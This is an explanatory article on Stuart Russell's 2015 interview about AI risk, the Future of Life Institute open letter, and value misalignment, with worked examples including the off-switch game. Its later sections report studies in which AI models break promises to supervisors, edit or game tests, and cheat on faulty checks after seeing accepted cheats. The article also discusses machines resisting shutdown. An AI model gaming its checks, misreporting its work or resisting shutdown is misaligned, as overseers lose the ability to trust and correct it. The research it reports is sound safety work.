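# "Fears of an AI pioneer": Stuart Russell's 2015 interview in Science

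## The interview and the debate it joined

"Fears of an AI pioneer" is a short interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The journalist John Bohannon conducted it, and the journal Science published it on 17 July 2015 in a special issue on AI. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, which set him apart from the entrepreneurs and physicists whose warnings about AI were widely reported that year.

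Russell told Bohannon that the fundamental risk is "explicit or implicit value misalignment", meaning that people give AI systems objectives that leave out some of what humans care about. He compared unlimited intelligence to the unlimited energy that first drew people to nuclear technology. He said that dismissing the risk because one doubts that machines will ever reach or pass human intelligence was like driving at a cliff and hoping to run out of gas. He also wanted universities to train AI students to think about human values the way fusion researchers think about containment.

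These points come from *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons*, which the security company Sophos published on its site Sophos News on 24 July 2015. The article is the fullest available report of the interview. This account relies on similar published reports and on what Russell wrote and said elsewhere in 2014 and 2015.

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximize; researchers also call it a utility function or a reward function. Value alignment is agreement between a machine's objective and what people care about, and value misalignment is a gap between the two. A superintelligence is a machine that exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. Sophos News said superintelligence was "probably decades away", if it was coming at all.

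Most of the special issue dealt with progress. After an introduction titled "Rise of the Machines", Michael Jordan and Tom Mitchell reviewed machine learning, Julia Hirschberg and Christopher Manning covered the processing of human language, and David Parkes and Michael Wellman covered the links between AI and economic reasoning. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote about "computational rationality", an approach to intelligence that they applied to both brains and machines. Horvitz also wrote an article with Deirdre Mulligan on data and privacy. Bohannon wrote two news stories, "The synthetic therapist" and the Russell interview. Judging by the contents list, little besides the interview addressed whether AI as a whole might go badly wrong.

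### Russell's work before 2015

A few months earlier, Russell told the journalist Natalie Wolchover how he entered the field, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). At school in London he wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses, and the next year a chess program that ran on a mainframe at Imperial College. He took a physics degree at Oxford and then chose computer science at Stanford over theoretical physics. By 2015 he had published more than 200 papers and founded Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems.

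The textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google. According to his Munk Debates biography, *Stuart Russell*, 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. The first edition, published in 1994, two decades before the Science interview, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine that he included it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question much, probably because success looked too far off. He thought success might be "the biggest event in human history" and deserved much more thought for that reason alone.

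Russell's research bears on the worry more directly than the textbook does. While working on his thesis in the 1980s, he ran into a problem with the usual definition of a rational agent as one that picks the course of action that best achieves its goal. Taken literally, the definition requires the agent to compare every sequence of actions over the entire future, which no computer can do. Russell estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 20 trillion physical actions and a trip to a conference about 1.3 billion, and nobody plans that many steps ahead. Real decision-makers take shortcuts. A chess program looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and guesses how good the resulting positions are. People plan with large, abstract actions ("book a flight", "take a taxi") and fill in the detail when they get there.

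Russell thought in 2015 that machines still lacked this second ability, and that it was one of "two or three problems" whose solution might leave no major obstacle before human-level AI. All of this work is about how a machine can pursue a given objective well. The argument he found most convincing by 2015 was about what happens when a machine becomes very good at pursuing an objective that is slightly wrong. His thirty years of work on how machines pursue objectives put him in a good position to worry about this problem, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to work on it.

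### The January 2015 open letter

Six months before the interview, Russell had helped launch an open letter that did much to make the subject respectable among AI researchers. The letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded the institute, a nonprofit, the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The programme, listed in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), ranged from the labour market and car makers' liability to a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Russell sat on the organising committee and gave one of the four opening talks, on the long-term future of intelligence. The institute kept the press out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission.

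In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) puts attendance at about 80 and writes that "essentially everyone" had signed by the end. That fits with the figure from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, which reported over 70 signatories on 11 January in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mild. It lists recent successes such as speech recognition and machine translation, and says progress will probably continue because once a technique makes money, even small improvements attract more investment. It says the benefits could be huge and the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". It recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", with the aim that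 "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

The nearest the letter comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it does not ask anyone to slow down, stop or regulate AI. Superintelligence does come up in the longer document attached to it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of that document, begin with jobs, law, privacy and software that works as intended, and reach superintelligent machines at the end of their long-term section, as a topic for study. (The letter and the research priorities paper share a title, which has caused some confusion.)

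Newspapers nevertheless read the letter as an alarm. A BBC News headline said experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, which Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called false. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm that kind of coverage. He said a person could worry about machines taking over, but that it was "not that big of a worry for us". Within days, the magazine added a correction conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Both readings had some basis, because Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought such fears were giving their field a bad name.

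Accounts differ on who wrote the letter. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell drafted it and was the first to sign. Galef (2015), writing for the institute in *January 2015 Newsletter*, calls it "FLI-organized" and names no author. One clue is that whole sentences of the letter recur in the opening of the research priorities paper. In that paper, Russell and colleagues credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers, with "major input" to the first version, and thank some twenty other people for comments. Russell was probably a principal author among several, so "drafted by Russell" is a fair but loose shorthand.

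The list of signatories looks odder now than it did then. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, all signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and soon to co-found OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's systems, also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence for years. Three of the reviewers in the Science special issue (Horvitz, Mitchell and Parkes) had signed as well, so the concern was more widely shared among the issue's contributors than its titles suggest.

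Some of these people later argued against the fears that the press had read into the letter. Oren Etzioni, who signed as head of the Allen Institute for AI, later surveyed AI researchers and wrote that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* is a reply to him. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* reports that LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Both views are consistent with signing the letter, since someone can want AI systems to do what people want and still think a takeover absurd. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers shared Russell's fears in 2015, though it is better evidence that they no longer found the research embarrassing.

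The number of signatures on the letter rose fast and then levelled off. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) reported more than 4,000 by 18 January. When AI Magazine printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000. The institute's site now lists 11,251. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a far stronger demand, has 134,015.

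The same web page dates the letter to 28 October 2015, which is nine months too late. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and the Cambridge centre reproduced the full text the same day. The institute launched a new website in October 2015, and its July press release about grants is also dated 28 October, so that is most likely the date when someone moved the pages to the new site.

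### Musk's money and the first grants

Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference and was the letter's 37th signatory, soon gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute announced the gift on 15 January. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers among the letter's signatories were saying that safety mattered, and he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. Applications opened on 22 January, and nearly 300 came in.

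On 1 July, sixteen days before the interview appeared, the institute named 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over at most three years. Kumar (2015) lists some of them in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Three projects aimed to have machines learn what people prefer by watching how they behave. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff on keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Oxford and Cambridge got a joint policy centre. The institute held back $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever looked most promising later.

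Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 to the $6 million of Musk's money set aside for the round. Its staff had read the proposals and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. They had help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The extra money also solved a practical problem. Musk's gift had to go out in equal yearly parts over three years, so a round that included any shorter projects could not have spent it all without other funding.

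Open Philanthropy described the round as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and openly acknowledged its weaknesses, including that the research might turn out to be useless. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several applicants considered dropping out because the money hardly justified the paperwork. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds, and the grant-maker suspected that this partly explained why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind nearly all the AI systems people now worry about.

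Russell was among the winners, with a project on how machines can learn what humans value. When he told Bohannon that the field needed this work, he had just received money to do it. His section in the 1994 textbook is a good reason to think he held this view before he got the grant.

### The argument in the summer of 2015

By July, well-known people had taken both sides of the public debate about the dangers of AI. Musk had likened AI research to "summoning the demon", Bill Gates had said he did not understand why people were unconcerned, and Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, dismissed these fears as bad science fiction and asked what drugs the people who held them were on.

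A calmer version of the debate took place in Washington in the week of the grants, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put Russell on a panel with several other specialists. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that none of them expected killer machines any time soon. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, while very little time went into making it conform to human goals. Veloso, who had just won her grant, doubted that anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and pointed out that even a hair dryer carries some danger. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought AI researchers were too arrogant to be left to settle the matter alone. Russell said the outcome was still open and that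 "we choose what it's going to be."

Robert Atkinson, the think tank's president, accused some of the panellists of Luddism and repeated the charge in a report at the end of the year. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the charge "rather bizarre". In the research priorities paper, Russell and colleagues had already rejected the milder label "anti-AI", arguing that making sure AI does good is part of an AI researcher's duty.

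## How a wrongly specified objective leads to harm

Value misalignment, the risk that Russell put first in the interview, can do harm without any machine breaking down or turning hostile. Russell (2014) had explained why eight months earlier in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

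*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, also gives the assumptions behind the argument. The first is that human values are very hard to pin down, so a machine's objective may not match them. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it complete its task. The argument does not depend on machines being conscious.

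### Dividing the water

Suppose a factory and a town share 100 units of water, with f units going to the factory and t to the town. People care about both, and an extra unit matters less to whoever already has plenty, so let the value of a split be √f + √t. The designers measure only the factory's output and build a machine to maximize f. There are two variables (n = 2), and the machine's objective depends on one of them (k = 1).

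| Factory (f) | Town (t) | Value to people (√f + √t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the factory starts with 10 units, a weak optimizer that raises it to 50 makes people better off, and its designers could reasonably conclude that it works. A stronger one that raises it to 90 leaves people no better off than at the start. The strongest also takes the town's last 10 units, which adds about 0.5 to the factory's side of the sum and removes 3.2 from the town's. All three have the same objective, but the strongest does the most harm, and tests on the weakest would not have revealed this.

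Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people want more of every attribute of the world, all the attributes draw on a shared limit, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one that its objective includes. They also showed that, roughly speaking, the loss can grow without limit when the omitted attributes can fall very far and no gain elsewhere can make up for it. In the water example, the town cannot have less than nothing, so the damage stops at 10.

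### When the claim fails

The word "often" in Russell's sentence matters because maximizing f doesn't always harm the town. If the town has its own well, the machine gains nothing by changing t, however capable it is. If the town drinks water that the factory has used and cleaned, maximizing f even helps. The theorem covers neither case, because it assumes that the attributes compete. How reassuring this is depends on what the machine can control. A machine that controls only the factory's valves leaves the well alone, but one that can order pipes and pumps could connect the well to the factory, and the factory and the town would then compete for water.

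Designers could also set a more modest goal, such as keeping f at 50 instead of maximizing it, with a score of −(f − 50)². When the supply is always 100, this gives the split people want. When the supply varies, the expected score is −var(f) − (E[f] − 50)², where E[f] is the average of f and var(f) its variance, so the machine can also raise its score by making f steadier. Say the supply is 80 units in half of all years and 120 in the rest. An even split gives the factory 40 or 60, for an average score of −100. The machine can get a perfect 0 by always giving the factory its 50 units first, which leaves the town with 30 or 70.

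This lowers the average value for people only slightly, from 14.07 to 13.99, so the modest target is far safer than the greedy one. In the real world, though, some chance of a shortfall always remains, and a powerful enough machine could keep reducing it by building reserves, taking over the supply or stopping people who might interfere.

An objective can also go wrong because it counts the wrong thing. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts, the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A reward for having a clean floor would remove the incentive, but the designer has to spot the problem first. Employers face this problem too. A 1975 management paper is titled "On the folly of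 rewarding A, while hoping for B", and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same parallel with the economics of incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that employees have desires of their own, whereas a machine's misalignment comes entirely from what its designers fail to convey, since designers who could write down the right objective could simply program it in.

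### Learning the objective by watching people

Since nobody can write down the right objective, Russell wanted machines to infer it. He proposed a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to his 1998 paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine gets a score and looks for behaviour that raises it, as DeepMind's Atari-playing program did. In the inverse version, the machine observes behaviour and works out what score that behaviour would maximize. Russell gave Quanta Magazine the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn that people value coffee in the morning.

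Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner likes coffee. It assumes that someone who likes coffee makes it on a given morning with probability 0.9, and someone who does not with probability 0.1. Then it sees the owner make coffee. The probability that the owner likes coffee and makes it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the owner does not like coffee but makes it anyway is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot's belief that the owner likes coffee therefore rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

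If habit leads even people who dislike coffee to make it with probability 0.6, the same sight raises the robot's belief that the person likes coffee only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Seeing it on six mornings would raise the belief to 0.92 if each morning were independent evidence. But habits repeat, so the sixth morning may add almost nothing to the first. The result depends on the 0.6 probability for people who dislike coffee, which is an assumption about why people do things, and the robot cannot learn it from watching the coffee alone. A robot that wrongly used 0.1 would be 90% sure after one morning when it should be 60% sure.

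This is a precise form of a common objection to Russell's plan, that people are too inconsistent and weak-willed for their behaviour to show what they value. Russell agreed that people are like this and did not expect the problem to be easy, but he replied that machines can learn from much more than one person's behaviour. Books, films and the web record what people do and how others judge it: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." A robot that sees a smoker light up can also read what thousands of smokers have written about wanting to stop.

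Russell also expected the market to help, since no one would want to buy a robot after one had cooked a cat because the fridge was empty. This argument is persuasive when the buyer suffers the harm, but less so in the water example, where the factory is the customer and the town bears the loss.

People also disagree. Russell suggested that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, and admitted that this might be difficult. This is probably his weakest answer, because doing nothing about the water favours whoever has it now.

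Russell also used the phrase "provably aligned". Human values have no mathematical definition, so it is hard to see what anyone could prove about them. Proof also faces a technical obstacle, because Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, and similar limits apply to many other questions about programs. If a system can rewrite itself into any program, nobody can prove that all its successors will work as intended.

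Russell called the phrase deliberately provocative and proposed proving something more modest. For example, engineers can cautiously assume generous limits on how fast aircraft accelerate, then prove that a control program prevents collisions as long as real aircraft stay within those limits. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that the Atari program could never change its goal of raising its score, but harder if the program had a robot arm and could tamper with the console.

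Russell hoped to show that a machine whose values have "the basics right" cannot be very harmful. This is in tension with his own argument from n variables, in which omitting a single variable from the objective can be enough to cause harm. Russell saw the difficulty and said he did not yet know whether more intelligent systems would need ever more exact objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that they would, at least when all the things people value compete with one another. In their model, people can still end up better off if they keep revising the objective as the world changes.

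### Two games from Berkeley

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI took up this line of work and, with the Future of Life Institute and others, helped pay for the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began from two faults in the original technique. If a robot simply adopted the objective of an owner who wanted coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that people act as though nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning would do better to teach it. So they described a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's objective, which only the human knows.

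A simple example shows why it helps for a person to teach a robot what she wants. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she maximizes the immediate value, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps by a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that her preference is nearly even and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen objectives, demonstrations meant to teach also worked better than demonstrations meant only to perform well.

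The paper ends with the advice "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all" but to design machines that converge on the right one. However, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games are very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method for solving them that also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

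The other game is about switching machines off. Russell argued that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. He was responding to people who had argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot that is considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to stop it.

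Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person always judges correctly, because the action then goes ahead only when it is good. The robot leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what the person wants. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

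The robot has less reason to wait if the person might make a mistake. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act at once when e is above 0.4. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so it drops to 0.05 for a robot that is 95% sure. Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler on the way to preschool. But the machines that worried Russell most could easily lose the incentive to wait, because a superintelligence could become very sure of its conclusions and judge adults to be unreliable too.

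In a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell turned the idea into the principle that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human preferences. He thought this made it unnecessary to have Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must protect themselves.

### What current models learn to pursue

Neither game became a standard way of training AI. Companies first train a language model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers call whatever does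 the scoring the grader. Learning from human feedback loosely resembles Russell's remedy, since it infers something like an objective from what people choose. But the inferred objective is in the grader, and the language model need not have the uncertainty about it that the off-switch game requires.

Training gives a language model whatever tendencies earned high scores, since nobody writes an objective into the model itself. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that tends to do what the developer intended behaves the same as one that tends to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader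 that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then follows the preference its documents gave the grader, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers put these claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or suspect a test.

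They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but did poorly with the model trained to please users. Then they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its coding job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after seeing documents describing a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the more telling result is the drop to 9%, which shows that the model became more honest when it had evidence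 that honesty would score well.

The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On a harmless point of coding style, one of these models shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its unmodified version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

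These findings come from mostly short coding tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run, so the figures do not describe any released product. However, Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same thing in newer models. Anthropic found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

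The growing gap fits Russell's picture, in which more optimization makes a flaw in the objective matter more, but the source of the flaw fits less well. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late o3 version's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It also included how the grader would mark the task, and the model then broke its promise. The model had the kind of knowledge that inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to provide, but acted on something else. Russell hoped that machines would learn human values from books and the web, and language models have learned a great deal about them that way, but this does not ensure that they will act on those values. Value misalignment, which Russell said could be implicit, is broad enough to cover this, but his remedy was aimed at machines that do not know what people want.

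Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a problem more like the vacuum cleaner's by giving AI agents programming tasks in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

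Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

As Russell would have predicted, the agents exploited a gap between what the test measured and what people wanted, despite a plain written rule. But his argument assumes a fixed objective, which describes these agents poorly. Either 7% or 94% of them cheated depending on the record they were shown, although the model's weights were identical. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission, and that the record may also show agents a method that works. The cheating did not always carry over to new problems.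 When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Neither study tests Russell's claim about extremes, because all the harm occurred in small coding exercises. Vaid did find that a faulty measure does not always lead to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same kind of broken test and could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but it reported the fault in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

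## Why Russell wanted the work to start early

A wrongly specified objective does more harm the more capable the machine is. In 2015 no machine was close to the level that worried Russell, and he did not expect one soon. When Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers in a 2016 survey when superintelligence would arrive, Russell answered "more than 25 years". His case for starting early therefore had to hold even if the danger was decades away. In the interview he compared AI with nuclear energy and mocked the hope that progress would stop before AI became dangerous. Elsewhere he argued that even a small chance of disaster justified a modest amount of research.

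### Unlimited energy and unlimited intelligence

Russell told Bohannon that nuclear technology first attracted people as an "inexhaustible supply of energy". Sophos News quotes him as saying that unlimited energy and unlimited intelligence both "seem wonderful until one thinks of the possible risks." The comparison is useful because in both cases the benefit and the danger have the same source. The energy in atomic nuclei can heat a city or destroy it, and skill at reaching objectives works as well for a bad objective as for a good one. With nuclear technology, the weapon also came first. The atomic bomb was built in 1945, nearly a decade before any nuclear power station supplied a public grid.

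Russell had drawn a second parallel a year earlier, in a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he expected that once advanced AI existed there would be a race to improve and deploy it, as there was with nuclear weapons, and that regulation might struggle to keep up. At the Washington debate in June 2015 he added climate change to the comparison, and FedScoop reports that he spoke of a tipping point after which the harm becomes irreversible. The comparison supports starting early because people can't fix an irreversible harm after it happens, so they have to prevent it in advance.

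The race has since begun. The head of one AI company told Russell that the companies were in an arms race and that none of them could pull out, according to Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview from late 2025.

In other ways AI is unlike nuclear technology. Unlike a reactor, a machine with the wrong objective may have a reason to work around its operators. Governments can count and guard uranium, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. In 2014, Russell was fairly hopeful about policing superintelligent AI. He thought it would be much easier than policing engineered germs, because building such AI would take a lot of infrastructure and expertise, while nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria. This is still a good argument about training the largest models, but it doesn't apply to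 copying them.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a different difficulty in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the essay that prompted Russell's comment about King Midas. He imagines cheap drones that kill people and argues that it would hardly matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm controlled them, so society should worry about the drones. Intelligence, unlike energy, needs something to act through before it can do damage. Russell answers this in his comment, saying that a capable machine on the internet can already act through billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. Through screens it can reach people, who can operate nearly everything else.

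The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is how well anyone can measure the risk. Russell told Whitworth that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes today's AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". Those multiples are exactly what you get if AI carries a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, or 0.1% a year. Whitworth reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%. But that 10% is a guess, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate their figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

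### Hoping to run out of fuel

Russell used the cliff comparison in Washington two weeks before the interview appeared. "We're all working on pieces of it," he said of general-purpose intelligence, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). He said that if researchers succeeded, they would drive humanity off the cliff, and that meanwhile they were hoping to run out of gas. He suggested that "maybe we need to steer in a different direction."

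This is an effective reply to an AI researcher who says that human-level AI may never happen, because that researcher is counting on the field to fail at its own goal. But it assumes that the road leads to a cliff, meaning that success would be harmful unless someone changed course, and that people can already tell which way to steer. Russell has to establish the first assumption separately, through his argument about value misalignment.

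Sophos News contrasted the cliff line with Linus Torvalds's remark about drugs. Torvalds made the remark while answering a reader's question in *Interviews* on the technology site Slashdot, and his full answer is more substantial than the insult. He predicted that AI would come from "something very much like recurrent neural networks". Such systems learn from training instead of following rules that people can read, so he expected them to be unreliable and hard to turn into products. He therefore thought they would stay limited to narrow tasks like language and pattern recognition, and he foresaw no crisis in which "your dishwasher is starting to discuss Sartre with you". He added that every exponential is only the beginning of an S-curve, which eventually flattens.

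Torvalds was right that AI would come from neural networks and that they would be unreliable, but wrong that this would keep them narrow. The point about S-curves is true but not very reassuring, because the curve may flatten well above human ability.

Lanier objected to arguments from acceleration more generally. He wrote that it is absurd to say you will reach your goal soon because you are speeding up, "if you don't know the basic geography". This is a strong objection to anyone who names a date. Russell didn't name one, and the same ignorance gives no reason to assume that the danger is far away. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made a similarly limited claim in their survey of AI experts. *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (Sophos News, 2015) reports that they knew of "no compelling reason" to think that progress would halt.

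Robert Atkinson, the debate's host, doubted that there was a cliff. He expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality", which he thought was a very long way off. Etzioni had already made a similar point, complaining that the dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). Neither point refutes Russell's argument, since a machine can pursue a bad objective without intending anything in the human sense. But autonomy does affect how much harm a machine can do, and AI companies have since chosen to build agents. Russell had told GiveWell that a superintelligent theorem-prover would be less dangerous than an agent that makes decisions, because most of the danger from the theorem-prover would depend on what people chose to do with its answers.

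Manuela Veloso doubted that machines would have broad abilities. Even if robots played soccer very well by 2050, she said, they would know only how to play soccer, not how to scramble eggs, speak a language or walk down a corridor and turn left. The panel put superhuman machines anywhere from 5 to 150 years away, according to the host's own summary, ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* Yet Veloso wanted more money for research on building in protections, and Atkinson agreed that safety work should start now. He objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he feared would scare off funding or cause a backlash against AI.

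### Rutherford, Szilard and home insurance

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. Russell told this story often and took the title of his 2014 comment from it. The research priorities paper attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter pairs it with the example of Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite reached orbit.

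These stories show that an expert can be confidently wrong about what is impossible. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody collects the cases in which experts called something impossible and were right. AI also has a long record of overpromising, and Lanier complained about the "AI winters" that followed each round of it. Szilard had only an idea within a day. He did not demonstrate the uranium reaction until March 1939, so anyone who had taken him seriously in 1933 would have had more than five years to prepare. Those five years support Russell's case for early work better than the one-day gap does.

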